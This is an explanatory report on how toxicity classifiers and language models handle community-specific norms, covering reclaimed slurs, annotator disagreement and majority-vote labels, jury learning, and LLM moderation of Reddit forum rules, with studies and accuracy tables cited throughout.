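Meta expected users to make their intention clear, which this user did. That requirement suits pride reclamation much better than insular reclamation, because friends who greet each other with a slur don't add a caption to explain it. Reviewers also need to see any explanation the user gives. In a later case, a user posted eight images in January 2025 that together formed a poem criticising Argentina's government. The Oversight Board found that moderators had assessed only the one image containing slurs.

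The moderators' errors reflected some disagreement about the words themselves. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from its slur list for Arabic but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of the Arabic-speaking world. Organisations that the Board consulted also warned that some audiences may still hear a word as a slur whatever the speaker intends.

### Whether there is a judgement to grasp

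These disagreements support an argument against judging posts by a community's norms at all. If members of a group do not share an expectation about a post, the group has no norm that settles it, and a system that gives one verdict in the group's name attributes to the group a norm it does not have. Better training would not help, because there is no single answer for the system to learn. A majority vote produces a label without creating a shared expectation, and with six annotators a single change of mind can reverse that label.

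The argument is sound for some posts, but the evidence doesn't show how many. Two people can share a norm and disagree about the facts. They may both think that the n-word is fine between friends and unacceptable as an attack, and still label a post differently because one imagines friends and the other imagines strangers. Chance and colleagues told their annotators which group to imagine the author belonged to, but nothing about the relationship or the conversation. Some of the measured disagreement would probably disappear if annotators had that information, though the trans interviewee would still object to the f-word.

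A system also doesn't have to give a single verdict. It could report that a community is divided, or ask for context before deciding. To do this well, it would have to distinguish disagreement within the community from uncertainty about the context, such as when an author is equally likely to be in-group or out-group.

| | Members who would report an in-group author | Members who would report an out-group author | Forecast with the author unknown |
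|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Post 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Members agree completely about post 1 once they know who wrote it, so it is worth asking. Asking who wrote post 2 doesn't help, because members are divided either way. If a system reports only the final 50% for each post, a moderator can't tell whether to ask who wrote it or decide how to treat a divided community.

Measuring such divisions takes many more people than these studies had. If half of a community would report a post, the share among six randomly chosen members will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Getting within 10 points 95% of the time takes nearly a hundred people per post. A platform could survey that many people about each of a few hundred typical cases and train a model to estimate the rest, though the model's estimates would need checking against responses from the same community.

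Asking authors who they are has the same drawbacks as judging them by their profiles, since they may lie or prefer not to say. Some platforms avoid the question by letting readers choose what to filter, which suits a community whose members have different limits. But a filter for a word hides friendly and hostile uses alike. In a user study that Chance and colleagues cite, a participant objected to a switch for filtering the n-word because it would be particularly bad for African Americans who use the word among themselves.

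## Whose judgements a toxicity model learns

A conventional classifier is trained on one label per post, even when members of a community disagree about the post. Dataset builders usually choose that label by counting votes, so what the classifier learns to label as toxic depends on who voted.

### How a vote becomes a gold label

Suppose five annotators read a joke about a religious minority. The two who belong to that minority label it hateful, and the other three label it acceptable. By majority vote, the gold label is "acceptable". The training data then omit both the two dissenting labels and the fact that they came from members of the minority.

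Discarding the minority's votes on one joke has little effect on a classifier, but the effect grows when annotators split the same way over many similar jokes. Suppose five annotators label each of 1,000 such jokes, and two of the five call each one "hateful". That makes 2,000 "hateful" labels out of 5,000, but a majority vote leaves none among the 1,000 gold labels. Training pushes a classifier's score towards the share of similar examples that carry the label, so a classifier trained on the gold labels scores these jokes near 0, while one trained on all 5,000 labels would score them near 0.4.

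Real annotators are less predictable. The last column of the table assumes that each member of the minority finds 90% of the jokes hateful and each outsider finds 10% of them hateful.

| Labels counted | "Hateful", if every vote splits 3–2 | "Hateful", if opinions vary |
|---|---|---|
| The two minority members' labels | 100% | 90% |
| All five annotators' labels | 40% | 42% |
| Gold labels | 0% | 22% |

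When opinions vary, a classifier that accepts every joke agrees with 78% of the gold labels, which its developers might consider respectable, but with only 10% of the minority's own labels.

Voting cancels careless mistakes, as it did for the panels of moderators discussed earlier. But it also removes considered dissent, which looks the same in the data as a careless label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a toxicity classifier's measured performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the researchers took account of the labels that lost the vote. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

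### Members and outsiders

Outsiders are too lenient in the joke example, but Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found in *ModelCitizens* that they are more often too strict, at least by the standards of the group concerned.

The researchers started with 2,520 short posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. To add context, they had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post, once to make a harmful conversation and once to make a harmless one. After they discarded the poor attempts, they had 4,302 posts with context, or 6,822 including the originals. Three members of the group each post was about and three outsiders rated how toxic the post would be to that group, from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

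Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Usually, outsiders found a post toxic and members didn't, which the researchers call amplified harm. This was especially common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. Posts about Asian people showed the opposite pattern, missed harm, in which members found posts toxic and outsiders didn't. No single correction to outsiders' labels would therefore work for every group.

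Adding context reduced the two sides' disagreement over posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Some disagreement over reclaimed slurs may still come from missing context, but these results are a reason not to expect too much from supplying it.

The researchers then tested a range of systems on 669 posts kept out of training, treating the members' verdict as the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy of six of these systems.

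| System | All test posts | Posts with context |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| o4-mini, the best existing system overall | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| LlamaCitizen-8B, trained on members' labels | 75.2% | 74.5% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a system that called every post acceptable would score about 60%. OpenAI's moderation model barely beat that, and Perspective API didn't. The researchers made LlamaCitizen-8B by training the small Llama model further on the dataset. They trained GemmaCitizen-12B the same way, and it reached 74.7%.

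A further test suggests that the members' labels account for only a small part of the improvement. The same Llama model scored 72.3% when trained on outsiders' labels alone, a gain of 8 points compared with LlamaCitizen's 10.9. When trained on the majority vote of both groups, it scored 74.9%, which differs from LlamaCitizen's score by about two posts out of 669. Most of the gain probably came from learning the style of the posts and where people set the cutoff on this particular scale.

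The posts are also machine-generated. They come from Toxigen, a collection of text about minorities, and GPT-4o wrote the conversations around them. The dataset is a fair test of how people judge statements about a group, but it provides little evidence about banter among friends.

### The border between hateful and offensive

Many platforms remove hate speech but tolerate rudeness, so whether a post is removed can depend on whether annotators label it hateful or offensive. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined this distinction in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal.

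The crowdworkers disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, everyone objected to the post but they differed over whether it was hateful or offensive. The researchers emphasise this figure, but for the other 57.4% at least one person found nothing wrong with the post, which is a bigger disagreement.

The crowdworkers had highlighted the words that led them to their labels, which gives some evidence about whether they were careless. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of people who chose different labels at the border. In 58.2% of these pairs, more than half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have read the post in the same way but drawn the line between labels in different places, although three labels are too few to show this for any one post.

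Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of a classifier. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from vote shares, so a 2–1 split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 crowdworkers and averaged their predicted answers. The researchers count all three as attempted fixes, though the first is standard practice.

| Training labels | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | Confidence when wrong at the border |
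|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Shares of the vote | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| Each crowdworker's own | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

None of them did well on disputed posts, and the version that modelled individuals did worst. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, in how people label the posts. They suggest a graded scale of harm and more annotators from the communities the posts target, with proper pay, warnings and psychological support for people who would read abuse of their own group.

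The table doesn't fully support the conclusion, because every column treats the majority's answer as correct. When a vote splits 2–1, one of the three crowdworkers is counted as wrong, so the crowdworkers themselves would score only 67% on such posts. A model that had learned the dissenter's view perfectly would be marked wrong for expressing it. The results show that these methods can't recover the majority's answer on disputed posts, but they are poor evidence about whether the methods can represent a disagreement.

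The last column is more useful for that question, and its figures support modelling individuals. When the majority-label version was wrong on borderline cases, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the individual version. A platform that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch more of the individual version's errors.

### Unequal protection

The effect of unrepresentative raters on a whole platform is harder to measure, because platforms rarely publish who their moderators and annotators are. Chen and Lee simulated it using 501,540 ratings that 16,221 people in the United States gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

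Groups mostly differed by only a few percentage points in how often they wanted the same comment removed. The estimated rate was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and 31% for others. It was 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents.

Chen and Lee then simulated thousands of teams of 20 moderators with different compositions. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it and let that person's answer decide whether it stayed up. They measured a group's protection as the percentage by which moderation reduced the average toxicity the group perceived. For example, if women rate all the comments 1.5 on average and the remaining ones 1.2, their protection is 20%.

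Small differences in individual answers added up. As the share of men in a team rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team with the age, education and gender profile of Reddit's moderators gave men 15.0% protection and women 12.1%. A team that matched the national population gave men 14.9% and women 17.5%.

However, matching the team to the population did not protect everyone equally, because a minority with different standards is still outvoted on most decisions. Black people had the lowest protection of any racial group under all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried, at between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB people caught up with others only when they made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population.

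Part of this pattern could come from the method. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the moderator deciding on it might also be the only Black or LGB person who had rated it. If that rating also counts as the group's perception, groups will seem best protected by their own members. But the pattern persisted when Chen and Lee had panels of five decide by majority vote. LGB people then needed about 70% of the seats for equal protection, and Black people about 60%. Most panel members had never rated the comment, so this overlap between moderator and rater should nearly disappear.

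The simulation also measures only protection from toxic comments. It doesn't count harmless posts that moderators misread and remove, a separate harm that falls heavily on Black users, as described in earlier sections. A team could protect users better from toxic comments while wrongly removing more harmless posts.

Chen and Lee had to train a model to estimate how each person would have judged comments that person never saw, in order to find out how a majority of five would have voted. The main technical alternative to gold labels also estimates each person's judgements of comments they never saw.

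### Jury learning

Jury learning, a method developed by Gordon and colleagues, keeps each annotator's ratings separate. It works much like a film recommendation service, which predicts how you will rate a film from your past ratings and those of people like you. The researchers used the same dataset as Chen and Lee, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings, and each person rated at least 20 comments and answered questions about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

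The model predicts how a particular annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It does this by combining three sets of numbers, which represent the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to.

The operator then decides who should judge. The standard jury has twelve seats, and the operator might give six to women and six to men, or reserve four for Black women. The program randomly picks annotators who fit each seat's description, predicts their ratings and averages them. Since another draw might give a different result, it does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. In Gordon and colleagues' tests, a verdict of 1 or more counted as toxic. The operator can also see how many juries disagreed with the verdict and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse it.

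In the case of the joke about a religious minority, suppose that the model predicts an average rating of 2.4 from members and 0.5 from everyone else. A jury with three members gives

(3 × 2.4 + 9 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.98,

and the joke stays up. With four members the result is

(4 × 2.4 + 8 × 0.5) / 12 = 1.13,

and it comes down. In a yes-or-no vote, the four members would lose by eight to four. Averaging takes account of how strongly people object, which helps a minority that minds a great deal. It also means that three jurors who rate a comment 4 can condemn it when the other nine rate it 0.

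The predictions were much closer to individual people's ratings than those of a standard classifier, which gives one score for everybody. The table shows the mean absolute error on the scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model uses | Mean error |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

The standard classifier made its least accurate predictions for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly removing the gap between the two groups.

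Information about people's groups reduced the error by 0.09 points, and information about the individual reduced it by a further 0.20. People of the same race, gender and politics evidently differ considerably in what they find toxic. An operator who chooses jurors by category controls which groups are represented but leaves the individual differences, which have a larger influence, to chance.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar services to choose a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the answers. Non-White people had 2.9 times the representation on these juries that they had among the original annotators, and non-binary people had 31.5 times. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changes were mostly on divisive comments, as one would hope. Two annotators picked at random disagreed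 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

The 13.6% is not purely the effect of choosing different jurors, because it comes from comparing a jury-learning model with an ordinary classifier. Some decisions might have changed even with a jury that mirrored the original annotators. A changed decision also isn't necessarily better, since there is no agreed answer to check it against. Gordon and colleagues do show that their model predicts the ratings of the kinds of people the moderators chose more accurately than the standard classifier does, with an error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

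Muhumuza and colleagues found that modelling individuals gave worse results, but they compared predictions with the majority's label, whereas Gordon and colleagues compared them with each person's own. Muhumuza and colleagues also gave all 106 crowdworkers' predictions equal weight when averaging them, which is close to majority rule. They couldn't try jury learning, because HateXplain has no information about who its annotators were.

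### Dissenters are harder to predict

Methods that predict each person's ratings may work least well for the people whom majority voting overrides. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted held-out ratings in 46 datasets, many of them about hate speech, politeness or abuse. The errors were larger for annotators who disagreed with others more often.

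People who had rated more texts were not significantly easier to predict, so collecting more ratings from each person may not improve predictions. But this compares different people, so it doesn't prove that more ratings from a given dissenter would be useless.

Some of these dissenters may have been careless, and no algorithm can predict random answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues also did not test Gordon and colleagues' own model, which may be more accurate. Still, an operator who gives a seat to someone with unusual views should expect a less accurate prediction for that seat than for others, and would benefit from measuring the error for dissenters separately.

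### How well language models predict disagreement

Jury learning needs a large collection of ratings by people who have described themselves. A platform could avoid the expense of collecting them if language models already contained enough information about how different people judge. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) describes one attempt to use language models this way, by prompting a model to judge a text as a given kind of person would. Some prompts include a summary of that person's values, which another model wrote from 14 labelled examples. Combining the answers to several prompts worked better than earlier methods.

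The best evidence for this approach comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), in which people and models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. The correct answers came from asking at least 50 members of the relevant group for their own opinion of each comment. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as a percentage based on the opinions of three to five women.

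Because the question has a yes-or-no answer, the percentage also shows how divided the group is. An estimate of 50% for women, for example, means women are evenly split. But an estimate based on five women's opinions is an easy standard to meet, because the share among so few people can be far from the share in the whole group. Amin and colleagues also expect people to remain indispensable for more specific groups, such as those defined by several characteristics at once, about which models have less information.

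Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can pick out the posts that divide people. If a share *p* of annotators call a post hateful, the variance of their answers is

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when they all agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. The researchers correlated the variance implied by each model's estimate with the real variance. On posts from Gab, a social network, the best language model reached 0.46. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on thousands of posts with several human labels each reached 0.55.

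The language models did better on Gab posts that annotators strongly disagreed about. The best one's estimates of *p* were off by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.25 for the small trained models. So language models may be fairly good at estimating how a contested post divides people, but less good at identifying which posts are contested.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason their way to a single correct answer, as in mathematics. The reasoning versions did worse on strongly disputed posts. In 85% of the cases the researchers read closely, the reasoning versions treated the labelling guideline as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account. However, prompting an ordinary model to think step by step improved its estimates. Amin and colleagues independently found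 that reasoning could worsen estimates of a group's opinion, because the model shifted from estimating what people think to applying a rule. This matters for platforms because models that reason about a written policy are now a standard moderation tool.

Giving a model a few labelled examples does not reliably solve the problem. It helped Ni and colleagues' models on the Gab posts but made them worse on some other tasks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models given examples of hateful and offensive language often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgements.

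Training on the disagreement itself works better. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 9,649 posts in which five people judged whether each post was offensive. They compared the split implied by a small Qwen model's output with the actual split among the five people.

| Training of the Qwen model | Correlation with the human split | Mean error in the share |
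|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Majority labels | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| The researchers' method, which uses the split of the vote | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Training on majority labels pushed many of the model's estimates towards 0 or 1, as we would expect from the example of the jokes. The new method also didn't reduce accuracy, since the model predicted the majority's label for 84% of posts, compared with 82% after training on majority labels. These correlations with the split aren't comparable with Ni and colleagues' correlations with the variance, because a model can get a good correlation with the split just by telling clearly offensive posts from clearly harmless ones. That doesn't help it predict the variance, which is low for both.

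The skill also transferred poorly. After the same model learned how people disagree about sarcasm, its correlation on offensive posts was 0.53, lower than with no training. A platform that wants good estimates of disagreement about insults will probably have to collect several people's opinions of insults.

The weakest result comes from a study of social norms rather than hate speech. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a set of scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a guest in India wants to eat while the food is hot, but custom requires waiting for the host. Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States gave 4,098 judgements of 63 scenarios. They said both what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate.

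The models often chose the same option as most people, but they were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with a correlation of 0.24 between its uncertainty and the participants', which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Telling the models to answer as a person of a particular country, age and gender did not reliably bring their answers closer to those of the participants.

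The method may make the models look worse than they are. Borah and colleagues measured uncertainty by checking whether a model's choice changed when it answered as different people. In 95% of Ni and colleagues' comparisons, asking a model directly for the share of people who would agree gave a better estimate of disagreement than collecting repeated answers. Most of the models in PACT were also small. Larger ones might do better, but in Ni and colleagues' tests, size improved predictions of the majority's label more than predictions of disagreement.

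Participants in PACT agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, which is a problem for any system that treats a country as having one opinion. People may see more exceptions to customs they know well. If so, a panel of outsiders could agree strongly about a community's norm and still be wrong about how settled it is.

### Who sits on the jury

Even with perfectly accurate predictions, an operator would have to choose who sits on the jury, and that choice can change the verdict. If the religious minority in the joke example makes up 5% of the population, a jury that mirrors the population would have at most one member of the minority. Its average rating would be 0.66, and the joke would stay up. A jury with six members of the minority would have an average rating of 1.45 and would remove the joke.

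Explaining their choices, 13 of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they prioritized the groups that the sample comments attacked. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. These aims can conflict, because giving every group equal seats leaves fewer for the group under attack.

One compromise is to vary the jury's makeup by subject. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site that reserves four of the twelve seats for women when a story is about women's rights. Someone still has to decide what a post is about and who counts as a member of the group. A seat marked "LGBTQ+" might go to a gay man, but the trans interviewee in the study of reclaimed slurs saw gay men's use of the f-word as coming from outside the group.

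The operator can also choose a bad jury, by mistake or deliberately. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists will produce a racist classifier, and that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone try out alternatives. Users could then at least argue about whose judgements count, a choice that goes unnoticed under majority voting. But publishing the composition could also expose the annotators, since a juror with a rare combination of characteristics may be easy to identify.

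A platform can choose only among people who are already in the data. It can't select members of the amateur football club, because the toxicity dataset records its annotators' race, gender and politics but not which football club they play for. To find out how the club judges "old bastard", the platform would have to ask some of the club's members.

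## Enforcing the rules of individual Reddit communities

Reddit has more than 100,000 forums, and members of each community already judge its posts, often leaving a record of their decisions. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state of California, Reddit explains that volunteer moderators write and enforce each forum's rules and make most moderation decisions without the company's involvement. Researchers can therefore compare a model's verdict on a comment with that of someone who knows the forum.

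### Written rules and unwritten customs

Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 forums. Some rules are precise, and others are so vague that they leave nearly everything to custom. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, quote an example of each: "Do not post users' personal information" and "Rule 1: don't be a dick".

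*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) describes earlier research that inferred community norms from comments removed in 100 Reddit forums. Some norms, such as the one against personal attacks, applied across Reddit, while others applied only in a group of forums or a single one. The paper also describes a study which found that approved and removed comments shared many traits, including toxicity and insults. Harsh language alone is therefore a poor guide to what moderators will remove.

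*LLM-Mod* (2024) explored whether a language model could identify rule violations on Reddit. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such early attempts as moderately accurate, because the models handled universally recognised offences such as hate speech but performed poorly on rules specific to one forum. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study with better results, in which models given a forum's rules detected violations with high accuracy.

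### Extracting criteria from past removals

Kim and colleagues tried to work out what moderators act on when the written rules don't specify it. They trained a separate classifier for each of 97 large forums, using comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and an equal number that had stayed up.

An ordinary classifier scores a whole comment without showing which words mattered. Kim and colleagues instead split each comment into two pieces. For example, "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question". Their model scored each piece separately, added the scores and converted the sum into a probability of removal. Because the splits were random, the model learned to score fragments of many lengths. The researchers could then score a single phrase in each forum, which they did for thousands of phrases in 60 forums.

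| Phrase | r/history | r/politics | r/Games | Average forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "holy shit" | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| "fucked up" | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Tesla" | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| "do you speak english" | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

In r/politics, people asked "do you speak english" to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Someone who knew only that the forum had a civility rule would be unlikely to guess this.

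The scores also suggested criteria that the written rules only imply. In r/Games, the names of games companies scored high, and the researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of those companies. Place names such as "Utah" also scored unusually high there, which suggests that r/Games enforces the common rule against off-topic comments more strictly than most communities do. In r/fantasyfootball, high-scoring phrases included "should I use". The forum bans separate threads about a member's own team, but the data didn't show which thread a comment came from, so the researchers couldn't check whether these comments broke that rule.

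The word "mod" had a score above 0.9 in 12 forums. When the researchers tested their 60 classifiers on 50 invented comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, 16 classifiers flagged all 50. Among the real comments, moderators in 16% of forums had removed more than 90% of those containing the word. The 90% figure probably overstates how often they remove such comments, because half the comments in the dataset were removed ones, while moderators remove only about 5% of comments on Reddit as a whole. If the figure comes from the balanced data, as it appears to, adjusting for the real proportions lowers it to 32% (nine comments removed for every 19 kept), which is still more than six times the usual rate. A classifier trained on such decisions could learn to flag any mention of moderators, and few forums would want that rule.

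To find out whether the extracted criteria predicted anything, Kim and colleagues compared their method with prompting ChatGPT, using 100 comments from each forum.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier trained on the forum's decisions | 0.81 |
| The researchers' model, judging each comment in two pieces | 0.80 |
| The same model, averaging scores for three-word fragments | 0.69 |
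| ChatGPT, given the forum's name | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT, given the forum's rules as well | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 |

Giving ChatGPT the forum's name helped a great deal, but adding the rules brought no further improvement on average. Kim and colleagues think that ChatGPT already recognised the most common violations, and that the criteria for the rest often can't be inferred from the rules. The test may also have understated the rules' value, because Reddit supplies only a forum's current rules, so ChatGPT probably received recent rules for comments that were years old. The rules did help in forums with unusual standards, but much less than training on past decisions did. In r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, while the trained classifier scored 0.82.

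The trained classifiers may have had an unfair advantage. The removed comments covered most of a year, but the kept ones came from only two months, so a classifier could score slightly higher by recognising topics that were current at the time.

### The same reply under two civility rules

To apply a community's rules, a model would need to know where a comment appears and what it replies to. In a hypothetical example, a home-repair forum and a political debate forum both have the rule "Be civil", and a member of each tells another: "You have no idea what you're doing. Please speak to a professional." In the home-repair forum, the comment replies to a photograph of scorched wiring and the professional is an electrician, so the moderators leave it up as blunt but useful advice. In the debate forum, it replies to an argument about immigration and the professional is a psychiatrist, so the moderators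 remove it as an insult.

A model that receives only the comment and the rule can't tell the two cases apart. With the forum's name and description, it would probably get both right, but only by guessing from the topic. If the reply in the home-repair forum were aimed at someone who had just given another member correct advice, it would be a sneer there too, and the model would need the thread to detect it.

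Unwritten customs are even harder for an AI system to apply. The home-repair moderators might remove every reply that only tells people to hire someone, because members go there to learn to do the work themselves and find such replies condescending. The system couldn't learn this from the rule or the thread, but it might from a few dozen past removals.

Experiments suggest that moderators' past decisions can help models more than the thread does. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 comments from 1,989 forums, each with a moderator's public statement of which rule it broke. It paired each with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. Models had to pick the broken rule from the forum's whole list or answer that no rule was broken, so always answering "no rule" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given the comment, the forum's description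 and its rules. Adding the thread, the original post and labels showing who wrote what raised its score only to 57.7%. It did best on civility rules, at 69%, and scored 43% on rules against low-effort comments.

The marking was strict. In a forum about Santa Monica, someone told another member "You must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other members, which counted as wrong because the moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills, though either rule would justify removing the comment. GPT-5.2 also found a violation in 28% of the comments that moderators had left alone, which strict marking can't explain.

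Mazzoni and Failla used the same collection to test the effect of precedents. With the written rules alone, Jev chose the right answer for 52.7% of comments in the six largest forums. When it also received the five most similar past cases from the same forum, it reached 65.1%. On the full test the gain was smaller, from 48.4% to 53.6%, probably because many forums had few past cases. Laya again gained little or nothing. Precedents evidently reflect customs that a forum's written rules leave out, but a small forum may not have enough of them.

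### When moderators overrule each other

Precedents are a clear guide only if moderators decide similar cases the same way, and Samory, Pamfile and colleagues note in *Asking For It* (2025) that communities enforce their rules inconsistently. Alipour and colleagues measured this inconsistency using 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made over five years in 24 communities that publish their moderation logs. Most of these communities discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so they may be more quarrelsome than Reddit in general.

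The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions about it. For example, Reddit's keyword filter, AutoModerator, might remove a comment, one volunteer might restore it and another might remove it again. The researchers treated the last decision as the correct one.

Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all decisions. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. An anti-racism filter removed a comment whose author joked about being a "europoor". Another filter, meant to block transgender topics, matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched".

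It is less clear how often human moderators disagree with each other. Alipour and colleagues report that 54% of the decisions in disputed cases came from cases involving only humans, which would be about 7% of all decisions. But they report that a human acted both first and last in only 8% of disputes, which would suggest about 1%. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both may be too low because a disagreement enters the log only if a second moderator looks at the comment.

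Moderators disagreed most when they had to guess a commenter's intent. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (when members of one forum descend on another to disrupt it) also made up larger shares of disputed cases. Rules about links and formatting caused few disputes. These figures cover only the minority of comments that had a usable reason in the log.

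When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices. That may be right, but the gap is small for a group in which some people have moderated since 2012. A senior moderator can also overrule a junior one because of rank rather than expertise.

### Six models on disputed and undisputed cases

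Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a forum's name, description and rules together with a comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. Half of the 24,000 cases were disputed, and half of both the disputed and undisputed cases had ended in removal. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove", so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. On evenly divided cases, always answering "approve" would score 0.33 and tossing a coin would score about 0.50.

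| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

No model did noticeably better than chance on disputes between humans. The models did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions, probably because a keyword filter's mistake is often obvious from the text. None of the six models was among the strongest even in 2025, and all of them judged each comment without its thread.

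The researchers also measured how much a comment's text helps to predict the final decision. They trained a classifier on other cases from the same forums and calculated

log₂ *p*(decision | text) − log₂ *p*(decision),

where the second term is the logarithm of how common that decision is overall. Since half of the cases ended in removal, this term is about −1. A positive result means that the text makes the actual decision easier to predict, and a negative one means that it is misleading. One comment began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and seems to be about an investment. Human moderators disagreed about it and finally removed it. Its score was −2.41, so the classifier had given removal a probability of only about 9%. Nothing in the comment's words explains the decision, but the thread might.

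Disputes between humans generally had lower scores than undisputed human decisions. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these cases are inherently hard and that better models may not be enough to solve them. But the scores show only that the cases are hard for one classifier working from the text alone, while the moderators could read the whole conversation.

### Reading a model's score when moderators disagree

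Low scores might mean that the models are about as consistent as people. Suppose that 60% of a forum's moderators would remove a certain kind of comment. A model that always removes it agrees with a randomly chosen moderator 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen moderators agree with each other only

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time. A score of 60% looks poor, but it is the best any model could do, and better than a typical moderator would manage. As with annotators who disagree about a dataset, some of what counts as a model's error is really disagreement among people.

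However, the disputed cases can't show that the models have reached this level, because of how the researchers selected them. In a dispute with only two decisions, the first moderator's decision by definition differs from the final one. Measured against final decisions, those first moderators would be wrong every time, so random guessing would score higher.

The less flattering interpretation is that the models fail where moderators most need help. Moderators need little help spotting a badly formatted title. A second opinion would be more valuable on trolling or harassment, where moderators disagree more often and the models' answers are least useful.

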